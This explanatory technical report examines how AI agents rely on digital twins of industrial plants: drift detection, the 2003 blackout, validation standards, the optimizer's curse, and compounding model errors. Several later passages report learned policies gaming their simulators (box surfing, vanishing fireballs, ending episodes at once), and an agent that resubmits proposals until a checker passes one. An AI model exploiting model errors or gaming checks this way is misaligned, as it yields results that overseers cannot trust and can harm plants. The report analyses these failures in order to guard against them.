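The result is worse if the thermometer is at fault. Recalibration then lowers k by 5% to match readings that are 3 °C too low. The twin now predicts 75 °C when the liquid is at 78 °C, so the physical model has the same hidden error as the simple one. Chen and colleagues suggest limits on k to rule out physically impossible values, but these wouldn't catch the error, because a coil could plausibly lose 5% of its performance.

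The obvious remedy is to treat the recalibrated parameters as measurements. An engineer who plots k over a year can see a steady decline and order a cleaning. A sudden overnight fall would more likely mean a fault in an instrument or a valve. The plot takes almost no effort to produce, but someone has to look at it or set an alarm on k.

### Detecting drift

Drift detectors are meant to distinguish a lasting change from ordinary fluctuations. One of the oldest kinds adds up small errors. It might subtract 0.5 °C from each error and add the remainder to a running total that can't go below zero, with an alarm when the total passes 5 °C. Random errors mostly cancel, while a steady error of 1 °C sets off the alarm after 11 readings, even though no single reading looks unusual. Other detectors compare the distribution of recent data with an older sample, and can give a warning before the predictions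 get worse. Chen and colleagues caution that such a warning shows only that the data have changed, and the model may still be good enough for its task.

A detector with a fixed threshold raises more false alarms the more often it runs. *OpenTwin* (2026), a paper on twins of mobile phone networks, instead uses a running evidence score that software can check after every measurement without raising the false-alarm rate. When the score grows large enough, the twin re-estimates its configuration and restarts its simulator.

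An automatic update can also make a twin worse, particularly if it uses a short stretch of noisy data. The Northwestern University group that wrote the review by Chen and colleagues has built a safeguard, described in *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026). A drift alarm starts retraining an idle copy of the model while the live version continues to run the process. The software then collects fresh data and tests statistically whether the copy predicts them better than the live model does. The copy replaces the live model only if it passes. After three failures in a row, the system can stop and call for a person.

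The procedure improved predictions in two simulated tests, one of them a metal 3D-printing process in which the material's properties changed gradually. In the printing test, the controller also followed its target more closely and broke fewer limits than it did with the alternatives. The researchers haven't yet tried the procedure on a physical machine. Better statistics also can't correct for a faulty sensor. The procedure selects whichever version of the model better matches the sensor readings, so if the thermometer has drifted, it will select the version that reproduces the thermometer's error more closely.

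Working out the cause of a gap between the twin and the plant is harder than noticing it. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulated a site with four wells and 15 instruments. The twin checked physical relations between the readings, such as whether the flows from the wells added up to the total. A classifier then attributed deviations to a faulty instrument, the weather or falsified data. It did far worse without the physical checks.

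Slow drift was still among the hardest cases. Even when the drift was large enough to see, the classifier attributed it to a faulty instrument only 48% of the time. It took a median of 7.3 hours to detect an instrument fault of any kind, and it missed 9% of them. The simulation deliberately made some faults and some falsified readings nearly identical, which accounted for part of the difficulty. The study used no field data, so real sites might be easier or harder. When the researchers moved the system to a second simulated site without refitting the twin, it labelled every alarm an attack.

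Language models can help operators interpret such alarms, but they depend on the list of explanations they receive. *AgenticTwin* (Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents the gaps between a twin's predictions and weather-station readings, together with a small reference file on sensor faults. The file's entry for drift lists sensor ageing and calibration shift as possible causes, and recalibration as the remedy. That is reasonable for a weather station, but in a chemical plant the same file would not prompt an agent to suspect a scaled coil.

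An attacker can exploit the same weakness, because all these checks measure agreement between data and model, and false readings that fit the model pass. In the oilfield simulation, the system raised an alarm in only 45% of the cases where readings had been falsified to fit the physical relations, and it correctly identified 2% as attacks. *Digital Twin Degradation* (2026) instead looks for timing inconsistencies between the plant and the twin. It reports detecting up to 98% of attacks in data from SWaT, a water-treatment testbed, with false alarms below 2%. Those are best-case figures from one testbed, and an operator who suspects falsified data would still want a reading from an instrument that isn't on the same network.

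### The 2003 blackout

A twin also needs data on which equipment is in service. On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). No AI agent was involved, but the task force's final report, *August 14th Blackout* (2004), describes in unusual detail how a live model stopped matching the system it represented.

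MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in part of the Midwest, had a program called a state estimator. It calculated the voltages and power flows across the network from measurements and a map of the lines in service. A second program used the result to test what would happen if another line or power station failed. Together they did much the same job as a twin that forecasts what-if cases. MISO normally ran the estimator every five minutes, though it considered both tools still under development.

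At about 12:15, the estimator produced a solution with an unacceptably large error. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have passed its status to the model. An analyst corrected the line's status by hand and had a good solution by 13:00. He had switched off the five-minute trigger to investigate the problem, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

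MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40 and restarted the trigger, but the estimator failed again. A second line, Stuart–Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and shut down at 14:02. It was in a neighbouring coordinator's territory, and its status had no automatic link to MISO's model either. The model therefore treated the line as live and could not match the metered flows. At 15:09 an engineer named the line as the likely cause. The operator told him, wrongly, that it was in service, and the engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve the model on that basis. A phone call to the neighbouring coordinator then confirmed that the line was out. The tools were fully back in automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the blackout began to cascade.

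During those hours the grid around Cleveland became fragile. A large generating unit shut down at 13:31 and a major line failed at 15:05. After that, losing certain other equipment would have overloaded the remaining lines. MISO couldn't see this or warn anyone. The Task Force puts more weight on other causes, chiefly lines that touched trees and computer failures at the local utility, FirstEnergy. With a working estimator, MISO could have issued a warning, though FirstEnergy might not have acted on it in time.

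The Stuart–Atlanta line had no significant effect on power flows around Cleveland, but one wrong entry about it stopped the calculation for the whole network. In one respect, MISO was better off than the owner of the tank with the bad thermometer, because it could see that its software had failed to find a good solution. An agent using the model would also need to know about that failure. If it had simply taken the latest good result at 14:40, it would have been working with an estimate of the network's state from 13:00, before the generating unit shut down, and that estimate would have become older still while the agent reasoned.

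After the blackout, investigators spent thousands of hours matching a model of the eastern grid to conditions at 15:05, comparing it with records from more than 1,500 locations. MISO later made its live model faster and easier to monitor. According to MISO's *Synchrophasor Data and State Estimation* (2017), the estimator started a new run every 60 seconds and took about 17 seconds to solve. Staff could track solution quality with a single index that combined several kinds of mismatch between the model and the measurements.

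## Deciding that a twin is faithful enough to act on

A twin can match every current reading and still be wrong about the effect of a change nobody has tried. Before an agent acts on a prediction, engineers need evidence that the twin is accurate for that kind of prediction, and they need more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. In practice, this evidence is often limited. In 2024, Willcox and Segundo judged in *The role of computational science in digital twins* that the publicity for twins outweighed the evidence of their success.

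### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers divide the assessment of a twin into three tasks. As the National Academies define them, verification checks that the program solves the model's equations correctly. Validation determines how well the model represents the real system for its intended use. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the results could be and how much each source of error contributes.

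Suppose the steam fails while the heated tank is at 70 °C. The exact solution of the tank's energy balance is 57.0 °C after ten minutes. A program that covers the ten minutes in one step, using the initial rate of cooling throughout, gives 55.0 °C. The 2.0 °C difference is a verification error, which an engineer can find without taking measurements at the tank, by shortening the step until the answer stops changing.

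The corrected prediction still needs a range. If the flow could be off by 5% and the temperature of the incoming liquid by 3 °C, the predicted temperature could be off by about 1 °C either way, which gives a range of 56 to 58 °C. Validating the model then requires a test on the real tank. If an engineer shuts off the steam and measures 58.5 °C after ten minutes, which is outside the range, the model has probably left something out, such as a steam valve that doesn't close fully.

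Terms such as "verification" mean different things in different industries. In its *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), the US energy regulator FERC accepts a definition of "model verification" as checking a model's structure and settings against the equipment's documentation. A supplier who calls a model "verified" may therefore mean either that its arithmetic is right or that its settings match the documentation.

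Engineers can do most of this work once for an ordinary simulation, but for a twin they have to keep repeating it as the plant and the model change. The National Academies say researchers have yet to establish how much of the checking a running twin could do automatically. According to the same study, methods for assessing fidelity are also less mature for models fitted to data than for some physical equations. This is a problem for agents because the fast surrogates they rely on are often fitted to data.

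### Fit for one decision

Engineers use the term "context of use" for the decision a model supports and the conditions in which people will use it. A twin that is good enough for one context can be useless in another.

If the tank's twin predicts daily steam consumption to within 1%, a maintenance planner can use it to decide when to descale the coil. The twin only has to get averages right over several weeks, and descaling ten days early costs little.

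Before raising the setpoint to 77 °C, an agent needs to predict how hot the liquid would get if the flow through the tank suddenly halved. If the controller cuts the steam after two minutes, the temperature peaks at about 78.7 °C. If the steam valve sticks and the cut takes six minutes, the temperature peaks at about 81.9 °C and the product spoils. A twin that assumes two minutes when the cut actually takes six will still predict daily steam use almost perfectly.

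The National Academies recommend choosing a twin's level of detail to suit the task, the available computing power and the acceptable cost. A very detailed model may run so slowly that engineers can't repeat it often enough to estimate its uncertainty. The National Academies also identify a separate gap in the mathematics needed to decide whether a complicated twin is fit for purpose.

A twin's context of use can change even if its software stays the same. If a company buys a twin to plan maintenance and later connects an agent to it, the old validation doesn't cover the new use. The same applies when an agent moves from advisory mode to closed loop, because nobody looks at each prediction anymore before the agent acts on it.

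### Evidence in proportion to harm

The main standards for simulation credibility require more evidence when relying on a model carries more risk. ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for medical devices, assesses that risk by how much the model influences the decision compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A model needs the strongest support when it is the only basis for a decision that could cause serious harm if wrong.

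NASA-STD-7009, which NASA introduced after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, has engineers rate a simulation separately on factors such as verification, validation and the origin of its input data. DNV-RP-A204, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, deals specifically with digital twins and extends the assessment to the sensor data and the organisation that maintains the twin.

For the tank, this way of thinking might lead to the following requirements.

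| Decision | Influence of the twin | Harm if it is wrong | Reasonable evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to clean the coil | One input alongside inspection | A cleaning too early or too late | Comparison with past records |
| A setpoint from 68 to 72 °C, with an operator's approval | The operator can refuse | Some wasted steam | Accurate predictions across that range on data not used for fitting |
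| A setpoint up to 78 °C, without approval | Decisive | Spoiled product | Trials on the real tank at those temperatures, including disturbances |
| Whether to remove the steam shut-off at 95 °C | It would replace a safeguard | Possible injury | Test results for the twin are unlikely to be enough |

None of the three standards sets an acceptable error for all twins. The plant's engineers have to choose the limit for their own twin, preferably before they see the test results.

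### Measuring the error

The best way to summarise a twin's prediction errors depends on the decision. Imagine that Twin A's predictions of a tank's temperature are always wrong by 1 °C, while Twin B's are exactly right in 95 tests out of 100 and 8 °C too low in the other five. Twin B has the smaller average error, 0.4 °C, but an agent that relied on it to run the tank 5 °C below the spoilage limit might ruin one batch in 20. The National Academies list average error, variance, worst-case error and risk-based measures as options, and say the choice depends on the use case.

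If a twin's predictions come with uncertainty intervals, engineers can test those too. The share of actual results that fall inside the intervals is called coverage, and for 95% intervals it should be about 95%. The intervals must also be reasonably narrow, since a twin that always predicted "between 0 and 100 °C" would have perfect coverage.

A twin's intervals can have good coverage overall but poor coverage under some operating conditions. If they contain the real result in 97% of 900 tests near 70 °C but only 77% of 100 tests above 75 °C, overall coverage is 95%. If an agent moved the tank to the higher temperatures, the real result would fall outside the interval almost a quarter of the time.

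These measures mean little if engineers calculate them on the data they used to calibrate the twin, so some data has to be held out of calibration. Holding out readings at random makes the test too easy, because a reading from 10:01 is nearly identical to those from 10:00 and 10:02, which may be in the calibration data. A better test holds out a whole summer, a type of product or every run above 74 °C.

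### How many tests are enough

Engineers who want to know how often a twin fails badly have to define a failure and count. On the tank, a failure might be a peak temperature more than 2 °C above the prediction. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is:

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent tests is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if 300 tests produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For n tests without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. A single failure in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% takes about 475 tests in total, with no further failures.

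Even a failure rate of 1% per change may be too high. An agent that made one change an hour would run into a failure about every four days. At 0.1%, it would run into one about every six weeks.

The tests also have to be independent, which takes a long time when the process is slow. The effect of a disturbance in the tank takes about 100 minutes to fall by 95%. If engineers leave that much time between tests, 300 tests take three weeks and 3,000 take about seven months. Meanwhile, scale would build up on the coil, and a twin that recalibrates itself would change its parameters many times. Strictly, each test counts only for the version of the twin that made the prediction. Testing alone can therefore seldom establish a very low failure rate for a plant that keeps changing, so protection against serious harm has to come from safeguards that work even when the twin is wrong.

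The 35-day ENEOS trial replaced about 3,400 rounds of adjustments, all on one column in one winter, and each round began where the last had left off. Treating these rounds as independent tests would give a failure rate below 0.1%, which is a stronger claim than the trial supports.

The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions the agent will create. For example, three thousand successful tests between 68 and 72 °C put no limit on the failure rate at 78 °C.

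### What plant records can't show

If operators have kept the tank's temperature steady, years of records may contain few readings outside 68 to 72 °C. Suppose an unwanted by-product forms twice as fast for every 10 °C of warming. Between 68 and 72 °C, a straight line matches the true rate to within about 1%, so a model that used the line would pass every test on the plant's records. At 78 °C, it would predict about 11% too little by-product. An agent seeking profit might well choose that temperature, partly because the model underestimates the by-product there.

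The National Academies consider data-driven twins appropriate where data are abundant and decisions mostly stay within the recorded conditions. Their example is an aircraft engine twin trained on data from a whole fleet. Predictions that go well beyond the data have to rely more on physical equations, but these cover only the physics that engineers put into them. The tank's energy balance, for example, would give a plausible temperature at 78 °C whether or not the liquid had started to foam.

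Records also mix the plant's response with the operators' corrections. Suppose an operator controls the steam by hand, and the incoming liquid cools from 20 to 15 °C. No sensor measures that temperature, but the operator sees the tank start to cool and raises the heat from 105 to 115.5 kW, which keeps the tank at 70 °C. The records show 10.5 kW of extra heat and no change in the tank's temperature. If the incoming liquid had stayed at 20 °C, the extra heat would have warmed the tank by 5 °C.

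The records are even more misleading if a cautious operator adds only 90% of the extra heat, so that the tank settles at 69.5 °C. A statistical model fitted to these records would predict that adding steam cools the liquid.

Testing on held-out data wouldn't expose the mistake. As long as operators keep responding in the same way, more steam does go with slightly cooler liquid, so the model predicts new records well. The model fails when an agent opens the valve for some other reason.

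Engineers can guard against this by building the energy balance into the model. They can also run experiments, such as raising the setpoint by 1 or 2 °C at random times, so that the change is unrelated to the incoming liquid. Such experiments disturb production a little and cover only the range the plant manager allows. The advisory months at ENEOS probably provided some similar evidence, since the moves came from the agent.

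### The UK airspace twin

The fullest published argument for a twin's fidelity concerns air traffic rather than a factory. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out an assurance case for a twin of the UK's en-route airspace, where aircraft fly at high altitude between airports. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a main claim to the evidence and assumptions behind it. The twin comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter. The twin is mainly meant for training and testing AI air traffic control agents, and the assurance case covers only that use.

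The main claim is that the twin has "sufficient fidelity and accuracy for its intended uses". It is broken down into 11 narrower claims in four groups, covering the data, the simulated airspace, the prediction of flight paths and the AI agents.

The researchers compare each stage with the one before to help locate errors. They check the prepared data against the real world, a replay of past flights against the data, and predicted flight paths against the replay. For example, the simulated airspace treats an instruction to fly faster than a certain speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed. Without the intermediate comparison, someone might blame the resulting error on the model of the aircraft.

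Flight records have the same problem as plant records, because every path reflects a controller's instructions as well as the aircraft's behaviour. The researchers also have records of the instructions, which many factories lack, but these contain errors. The source system sometimes labels "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team uses radar data to measure how long each pilot waited, and corrects the label.

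The most detailed evidence on flight paths is for descending Boeing 737-800s. Controllers don't know an aircraft's exact mass or how quickly its pilot will respond, so the twin generates a spread of possible descents. The researchers compared this spread with held-out flights.

| Quantity | Average gap between the simulated and real distributions |
|---|---|
| Airspeed | 2.7 knots at higher altitudes, 4.5 knots at lower ones |
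| Rate of descent | 180 to 187 feet per minute |
| Time to the bottom of the descent | 32 seconds |

They also measured the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions, which was 0.158 for descent time. This means that at some point after the start of the descent, the share of aircraft that had finished it differed by about 16 percentage points between the simulation and reality.

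The researchers set no failure thresholds for these measures, so it is hard to say whether the twin is good enough. They look at whether the distributions appear similar and whether new versions of the model improve on old ones. They do set a minimum for the twin's single best predictions, which must beat BADA, the industry's standard model. But a model could beat BADA and still be too inaccurate for an agent to learn from.

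Controllers normally keep aircraft at least 1,000 feet apart vertically or 5 nautical miles apart horizontally. An error of 180 feet per minute would use up the 1,000 feet in about five and a half minutes. But a gap between distributions isn't the error for any one aircraft, so these results can't show how often the twin would misjudge a conflict between two flights.

Other parts of the case for the twin's fidelity are still plans. The researchers want 95% of real results to fall inside the twin's 95% intervals, without making the intervals too wide, but they report no coverage figures. The predictor's training data come from July to September 2019, and the held-out flights appear to come from the same months, so the test is weak evidence of how the predictor would perform in winter. The twin can't yet represent holding patterns or instructions that depend on a condition, such as slowing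 down 12 miles before a certain point.

Keane and colleagues say they "do not yet claim" to have assured the twin, and describe the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce. Before the twin is used in live operations, they would expect stricter thresholds, a deliberate search for failures, and measures of extreme errors rather than average errors. They assume that engineers can assess the twin separately from the agents that use it, but acknowledge that the two might behave unexpectedly together.

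One of their ideas would transfer easily to a factory. They define the range of conditions that the data cover, so that the twin can alert an agent when conditions leave that range and the predictions can no longer be trusted. The tank's engineers could set a range of flows and temperatures, and make the agent return control to the operator outside it.

Research on industrial agents often doesn't compare the twin with real equipment. In *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, Ko and Lin (2026) had a language model propose changes to four simulated lines that sort surgical instruments, then tested the proposals in a twin. Studying how the twin's fidelity influenced the results would require independent physical measurements, which they left to later work.

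### Solar and battery models on the North American grid

Engineers have compared models of the North American power grid with real events for years, and the models have often performed poorly. Solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current. When a short circuit briefly disturbs the voltage, the plant should normally "ride through", staying connected and supporting the grid. Texas RE's *Verification of Models and Data with an IBR Focus* points out that conventional generators trip mainly under physical stress, but inverters can also disconnect because of a configuration setting.

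Grid planners simulate this behaviour with models that the plants' owners supply. They rely on these models much as an agent relies on a twin, to predict what would happen in conditions they can't test. Most of the models aren't twins, because nobody feeds them live data, and no AI agent was involved in the events below.

NERC (2025), which develops and enforces reliability standards for the grid, analysed ten large disturbances since 2016 in which inverter-based plants cut their output. The plants lost nearly 15,000 MW in total, about two-thirds of it between 2020 and 2024. Planning studies had not predicted these events. NERC reports in *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) that its own studies could not reproduce them afterwards, even though the engineers by then knew what had happened.

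ESIG's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* reports that the 2022 disturbance near Odessa, Texas, involved about 1,700 MW of inverter-based plants, and that none of the plants' models could recreate how they had behaved. Batteries may have the same weaknesses as solar farms. In two other events, NERC found that battery plants partly shut down during ordinary short circuits, and that most of the inverters came from companies that also supply solar farms.

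*Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*, the consultancy TRC's summary of the official investigation, lists several reasons the plant models were inaccurate. Some owners had used generic models that didn't match their plant's control software. Others had entered the wrong parameters or left out protective functions, and nobody had checked the quality of the models. These faults need different repairs. Quint's *IBR Modeling Update* distinguishes between whether a model can recreate a cause of lost power and whether it does. Correct settings will fix a model that contains the relevant protective function, but not one that lacks it.

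NERC then collected data on 150 plants and compared the settings that owners reported from the field with those in their models. It also compared the values owners had typed in to describe their models with the model files.

| Setting | Typed description matches model file | Field setting matches model file | Field setting matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to changes in grid frequency (on or off) | 96% | 87% | 87% |
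| Low voltage at which ride-through starts | 93% | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which ride-through starts | 95% | 52% | 37% |

The owners' model records of the voltage settings mostly matched each other but often differed from the settings on the equipment, so checking the records alone would have revealed few problems. The owners supplied the field settings, often with help from manufacturers, so some mismatches may be reporting errors. Those errors would still be a concern, because an owner who doesn't know a plant's settings can't confirm that its model is accurate.

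Standard tests can miss these mistakes. *Model Validation based on Events* (Cheng, 2024) describes the tests that the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, requires. Engineers subject the model to simulated disturbances, such as a 3% step in voltage or a 0.3 Hz step in frequency. A model with the wrong ride-through threshold could respond sensibly to all of them. Comparing the model with recordings of a real disturbance is more likely to expose the error.

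A correct model can also suddenly become wrong when a plant's settings or equipment change. In its May 2025 alert, NERC urged owners to make sure that firmware updates don't reset a plant's controls to factory values, and to update the model whenever the equipment changes. Owners had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for ignoring the advice. It had already found that many owners were not following its earlier voluntary recommendations.

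There are some signs of improvement. ERCOT's *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the ride-through failures reported in Texas in 2025 all stayed below 500 MW. Milder faults or better plant settings could explain this, so it doesn't show that the models have improved.

Standards that FERC approved in February 2026 will require grid planners to compare their system models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. These comparisons will expose some long-standing errors, but a plant whose settings change the day after one could go almost two years before the next.

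## How an agent's search exploits errors in the twin

When engineers validate a twin, they choose the test conditions without knowing where its errors are. An agent that searches the twin chooses a setting because the twin predicts a good result there. The setting may really be good, or the prediction may be too optimistic. The search can't distinguish these cases, so a twin that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the setting the agent picks.

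### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that if someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

Suppose a reactor must stay below 95 °C, and an agent uses a twin to compare 100 settings. All 100 would really peak at 96 °C, which breaks the limit. The twin's errors are independent between settings and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 °C. About 31 settings will therefore appear to stay below 95 °C. The agent picks the one with the lowest predicted peak. On average, that prediction is about 91 °C, which is 5 °C too low and appears to leave a margin of 4 °C.

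The expected gap is the standard deviation multiplied by a factor, κ, that depends only on the number of settings.

| Settings compared | κ | Expected gap | Peak shown by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 °C | 96.0 °C |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 °C | 92.9 °C |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 °C | 91.0 °C |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 °C | 89.5 °C |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 7.7 °C | 88.3 °C |

Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that the gap grows slowly, no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. But with a surrogate that takes a second per run, an agent could compare 10,000 settings in under three hours.

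In most plants some settings really are better than others, which reduces the expected disappointment. For three equally good options, it is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. It falls to 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they lie three apart. These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler published in 2007. A mistake in their original simulation had made the effect look much smaller (0.22 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart). But near the top of a plant's profit curve, where an optimiser spends most of its effort, many settings are almost equally good.

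Correlated errors change the result in two ways. Settings that differ by a tenth of a degree share most of the twin's errors, so 10,000 of them may count as far fewer. If any two errors in the reactor example have a correlation of 0.75, the part that varies between settings has a standard deviation of only 1 °C, and the expected gap for 100 settings halves to 2.5 °C. The shared part is still there, though. A thermometer that reads 3 °C low can make every prediction 3 °C too low, however few settings the agent compares. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, separates the two parts in a formula:

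expected overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ + c

Here σ is the spread of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between candidates, and c is the average shared error. Only the first part grows as the search gets larger.

Smith and Winkler propose pulling each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose engineers know that the reactor's true peaks vary around 96 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. True differences between peaks then account for only a fifth of the variance in the predictions (1 out of 1 + 4), so a predicted 91 °C becomes 95 °C. The calculation needs good figures for the twin's error and for the normal range of peaks, and engineers know these least well in untried conditions.

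### Good fit, wrong optimum

A twin's errors can also follow a pattern that leads a search to them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example where a straight line fits past data with arbitrarily small error, yet the setting that the line predicts will be best achieves nothing.

In *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026) found something similar in a chemical process. They used a simulated vinyl acetate plant in place of a real one, so they knew its most profitable operating point. They trained neural-network models of the plant in six ways, with 20 copies of each. Some models kept the known mass balances and learned only the reaction rates, while others learned the whole reactor from data.

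All six kinds of model passed the usual checks. Their average errors on held-out data were below 5% of the mean concentrations, and the 20 copies of each made almost the same predictions. Yet five of the six kinds were useless for finding the best operating point, because they had many false optima where the plant had only one. Extrapolation wasn't the cause, since the training data covered the whole range that the optimiser could search. In the worst cases, running the plant at the operating point found with the model reduced profit by nearly 30% when the model had mass balances built in, and by over 50% when it didn't.

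The failed models matched the concentrations but got the reaction rates wrong. An optimiser relies on how profit changes with each setting, and a model can fit the values well but still get these slopes wrong. One kind of model succeeded, but it was trained on direct measurements of the reaction rates, which real plants don't normally have. A model with the correct form of rate equation also worked, and knowing the chemistry helped far more than extra data. This model used about 0.25% of the data and lost at most 1.3% of the profit, even with noisy measurements.

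Random tests can easily miss this kind of error. If a twin greatly overrates one setting in 1,000, a test of 100 random settings has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. An agent that searches 100 settings may come across an overrated one about one time in ten. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the settings that the model rates highest.

### Errors over many steps

A controller makes a long series of moves, and each one starts from wherever the last one left the plant. The standard result on how errors add up is the simulation lemma of reinforcement learning. Suppose the same policy runs in the plant and in the twin, and earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less, so the policy in effect looks 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. If V is the expected total reward in the plant and V̂ is the total in the twin, then:

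|V − V̂| ≤ εR / (1 − γ) + γ · εT / (2 · (1 − γ)²)

The error εR is the largest possible error in the twin's reward at any step. The error εT is the sum, over all possible next states, of the absolute differences between the twin's probabilities and the plant's. Half of εT is the share of probability that the twin assigns to the wrong next states.

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. In a longer run, the twin can make more errors, and an early error leaves more later predictions based on a state the plant isn't in. Suppose the rewards are exact and the twin misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step. Over 100 steps, the bound is 9.9 out of a maximum reward of 100. Over 1,000 steps, it is 999 out of 1,000, so it guarantees almost nothing.

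Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the old formula overstates the error because it can count more than 100% of the probability as misplaced. Their bound gives 9 out of 100 and 500 out of 1,000 in the same two cases, and they prove that no smaller bound holds under the same assumptions. These figures apply to a fixed policy. An agent that finds the best policy in the twin and then uses it in the plant can fall short of the plant's best policy by up to twice these amounts.

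The lemma assumes that the errors stay below εR and εT in every state the policy could reach, and nobody can establish that from records of steady operation. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that needs only the average error on recorded data, but adds a second term that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from the recorded behaviour.

The lemma describes the worst case, and in many plants errors build up less than it allows. In the heated tank, an error in the starting temperature fades as fresh liquid replaces the old. Errors build up more easily where material accumulates or where a small disturbance grows, as in a walking robot. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, removed the smallest 30% of the weights in a neural network that simulates such a robot. The network kept 90% of its skill at predicting one step ahead,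 but only 39% at 100 steps (two seconds).

### Controllers that exploited their simulators

Singh also trained walking policies inside three rebuilt versions of that simulator. In their own simulators, these policies earned roughly two to two and a half times the reward of a policy trained in the original. In a separate physics simulation, they fell in all 80 test episodes, while the policy from the original fell in 10%. The recorded data contained 10,000 time steps and no falls, so the rebuilt simulators had no examples of falling to learn from and predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of episodes. Plant records often lack examples of failure too, because operators step in before a batch spoils.

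In simulation, a policy with direct control of a robotic fish's motor commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor can't reproduce. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) interprets this as the policy exploiting physics that the simulator leaves out, but the researchers never ran that policy on the real fish.

*The Open Ant* (2026), which describes a small walking robot, reports that policies exploited simulator errors in early experiments. Learning directly on the robot avoids this problem, but the robot gradually wore holes in its feet.

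*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case in which simulated hide-and-seek players learned to "surf" on boxes because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. In another older case, an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom found ways of moving that made the monsters' fireballs vanish, which wouldn't have worked in the real game.

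The losses that Dake and colleagues found would be much harder to notice than a robot falling over, because a real plant's managers don't know how much profit they could have made.

### Penalties, varied simulators and smaller steps

One remedy is to penalize uncertain predictions. Engineers train several models on the same data and subtract a multiple of their disagreement from the predicted value. *Learning-Augmented Optimization for Strategic Two-Echelon Spare Parts Network Design* (2026) instead scores each candidate design by one of the lower predictions in the group, so that a single model's overestimate can't give a bad design a high score.

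The disagreement is a better guide to where the errors are than to how large they are. In tests of the original robot simulator, Singh found that the disagreement ranked errors well at 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68% should have. Adding the penalty to a rebuilt simulator produced one policy that stood still and another that always fell. In a later simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode immediately.

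Models can also agree with each other and all be wrong. The 20 copies in the vinyl acetate study made such similar predictions that a penalty for disagreement would have been close to zero. Running the optimiser from several starting points in each copy might have been more informative, since it would have found many competing optima. Engineers still wouldn't have known that the plant had only one.

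A fixed safety margin protects less as the agent tries more settings. Suppose the reactor's engineers add 4 °C, or two standard deviations, to every predicted peak. A setting that really peaks at 96 °C then has a 0.6% chance of appearing to stay below 95 °C, but if the agent tries 100 such settings, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps submitting proposals to a checker until one passes.

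Engineers can also train a policy across many versions of the simulator, a method called domain randomisation. For the heated tank, they might set the steam coil's performance at random between 85% and 105% of its design value in each episode, and randomise the flow and the sensor error too. A policy that depends on one exact value will then do badly in most episodes. The trained policy will be more cautious, however, because it has to allow for conditions that the real plant doesn't have.

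Varied simulators help only if their errors differ. In the reactor example, averaging the predictions of ten twins with independent errors cuts the expected gap for 100 settings from 5 °C to 1.6 °C. The winning setting would still appear to peak at 94.4 °C, just within the limit. If all ten twins leave out the same side reaction, averaging them doesn't reduce that error. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests a more targeted approach, training the simulator against whichever policy best exposes its errors.

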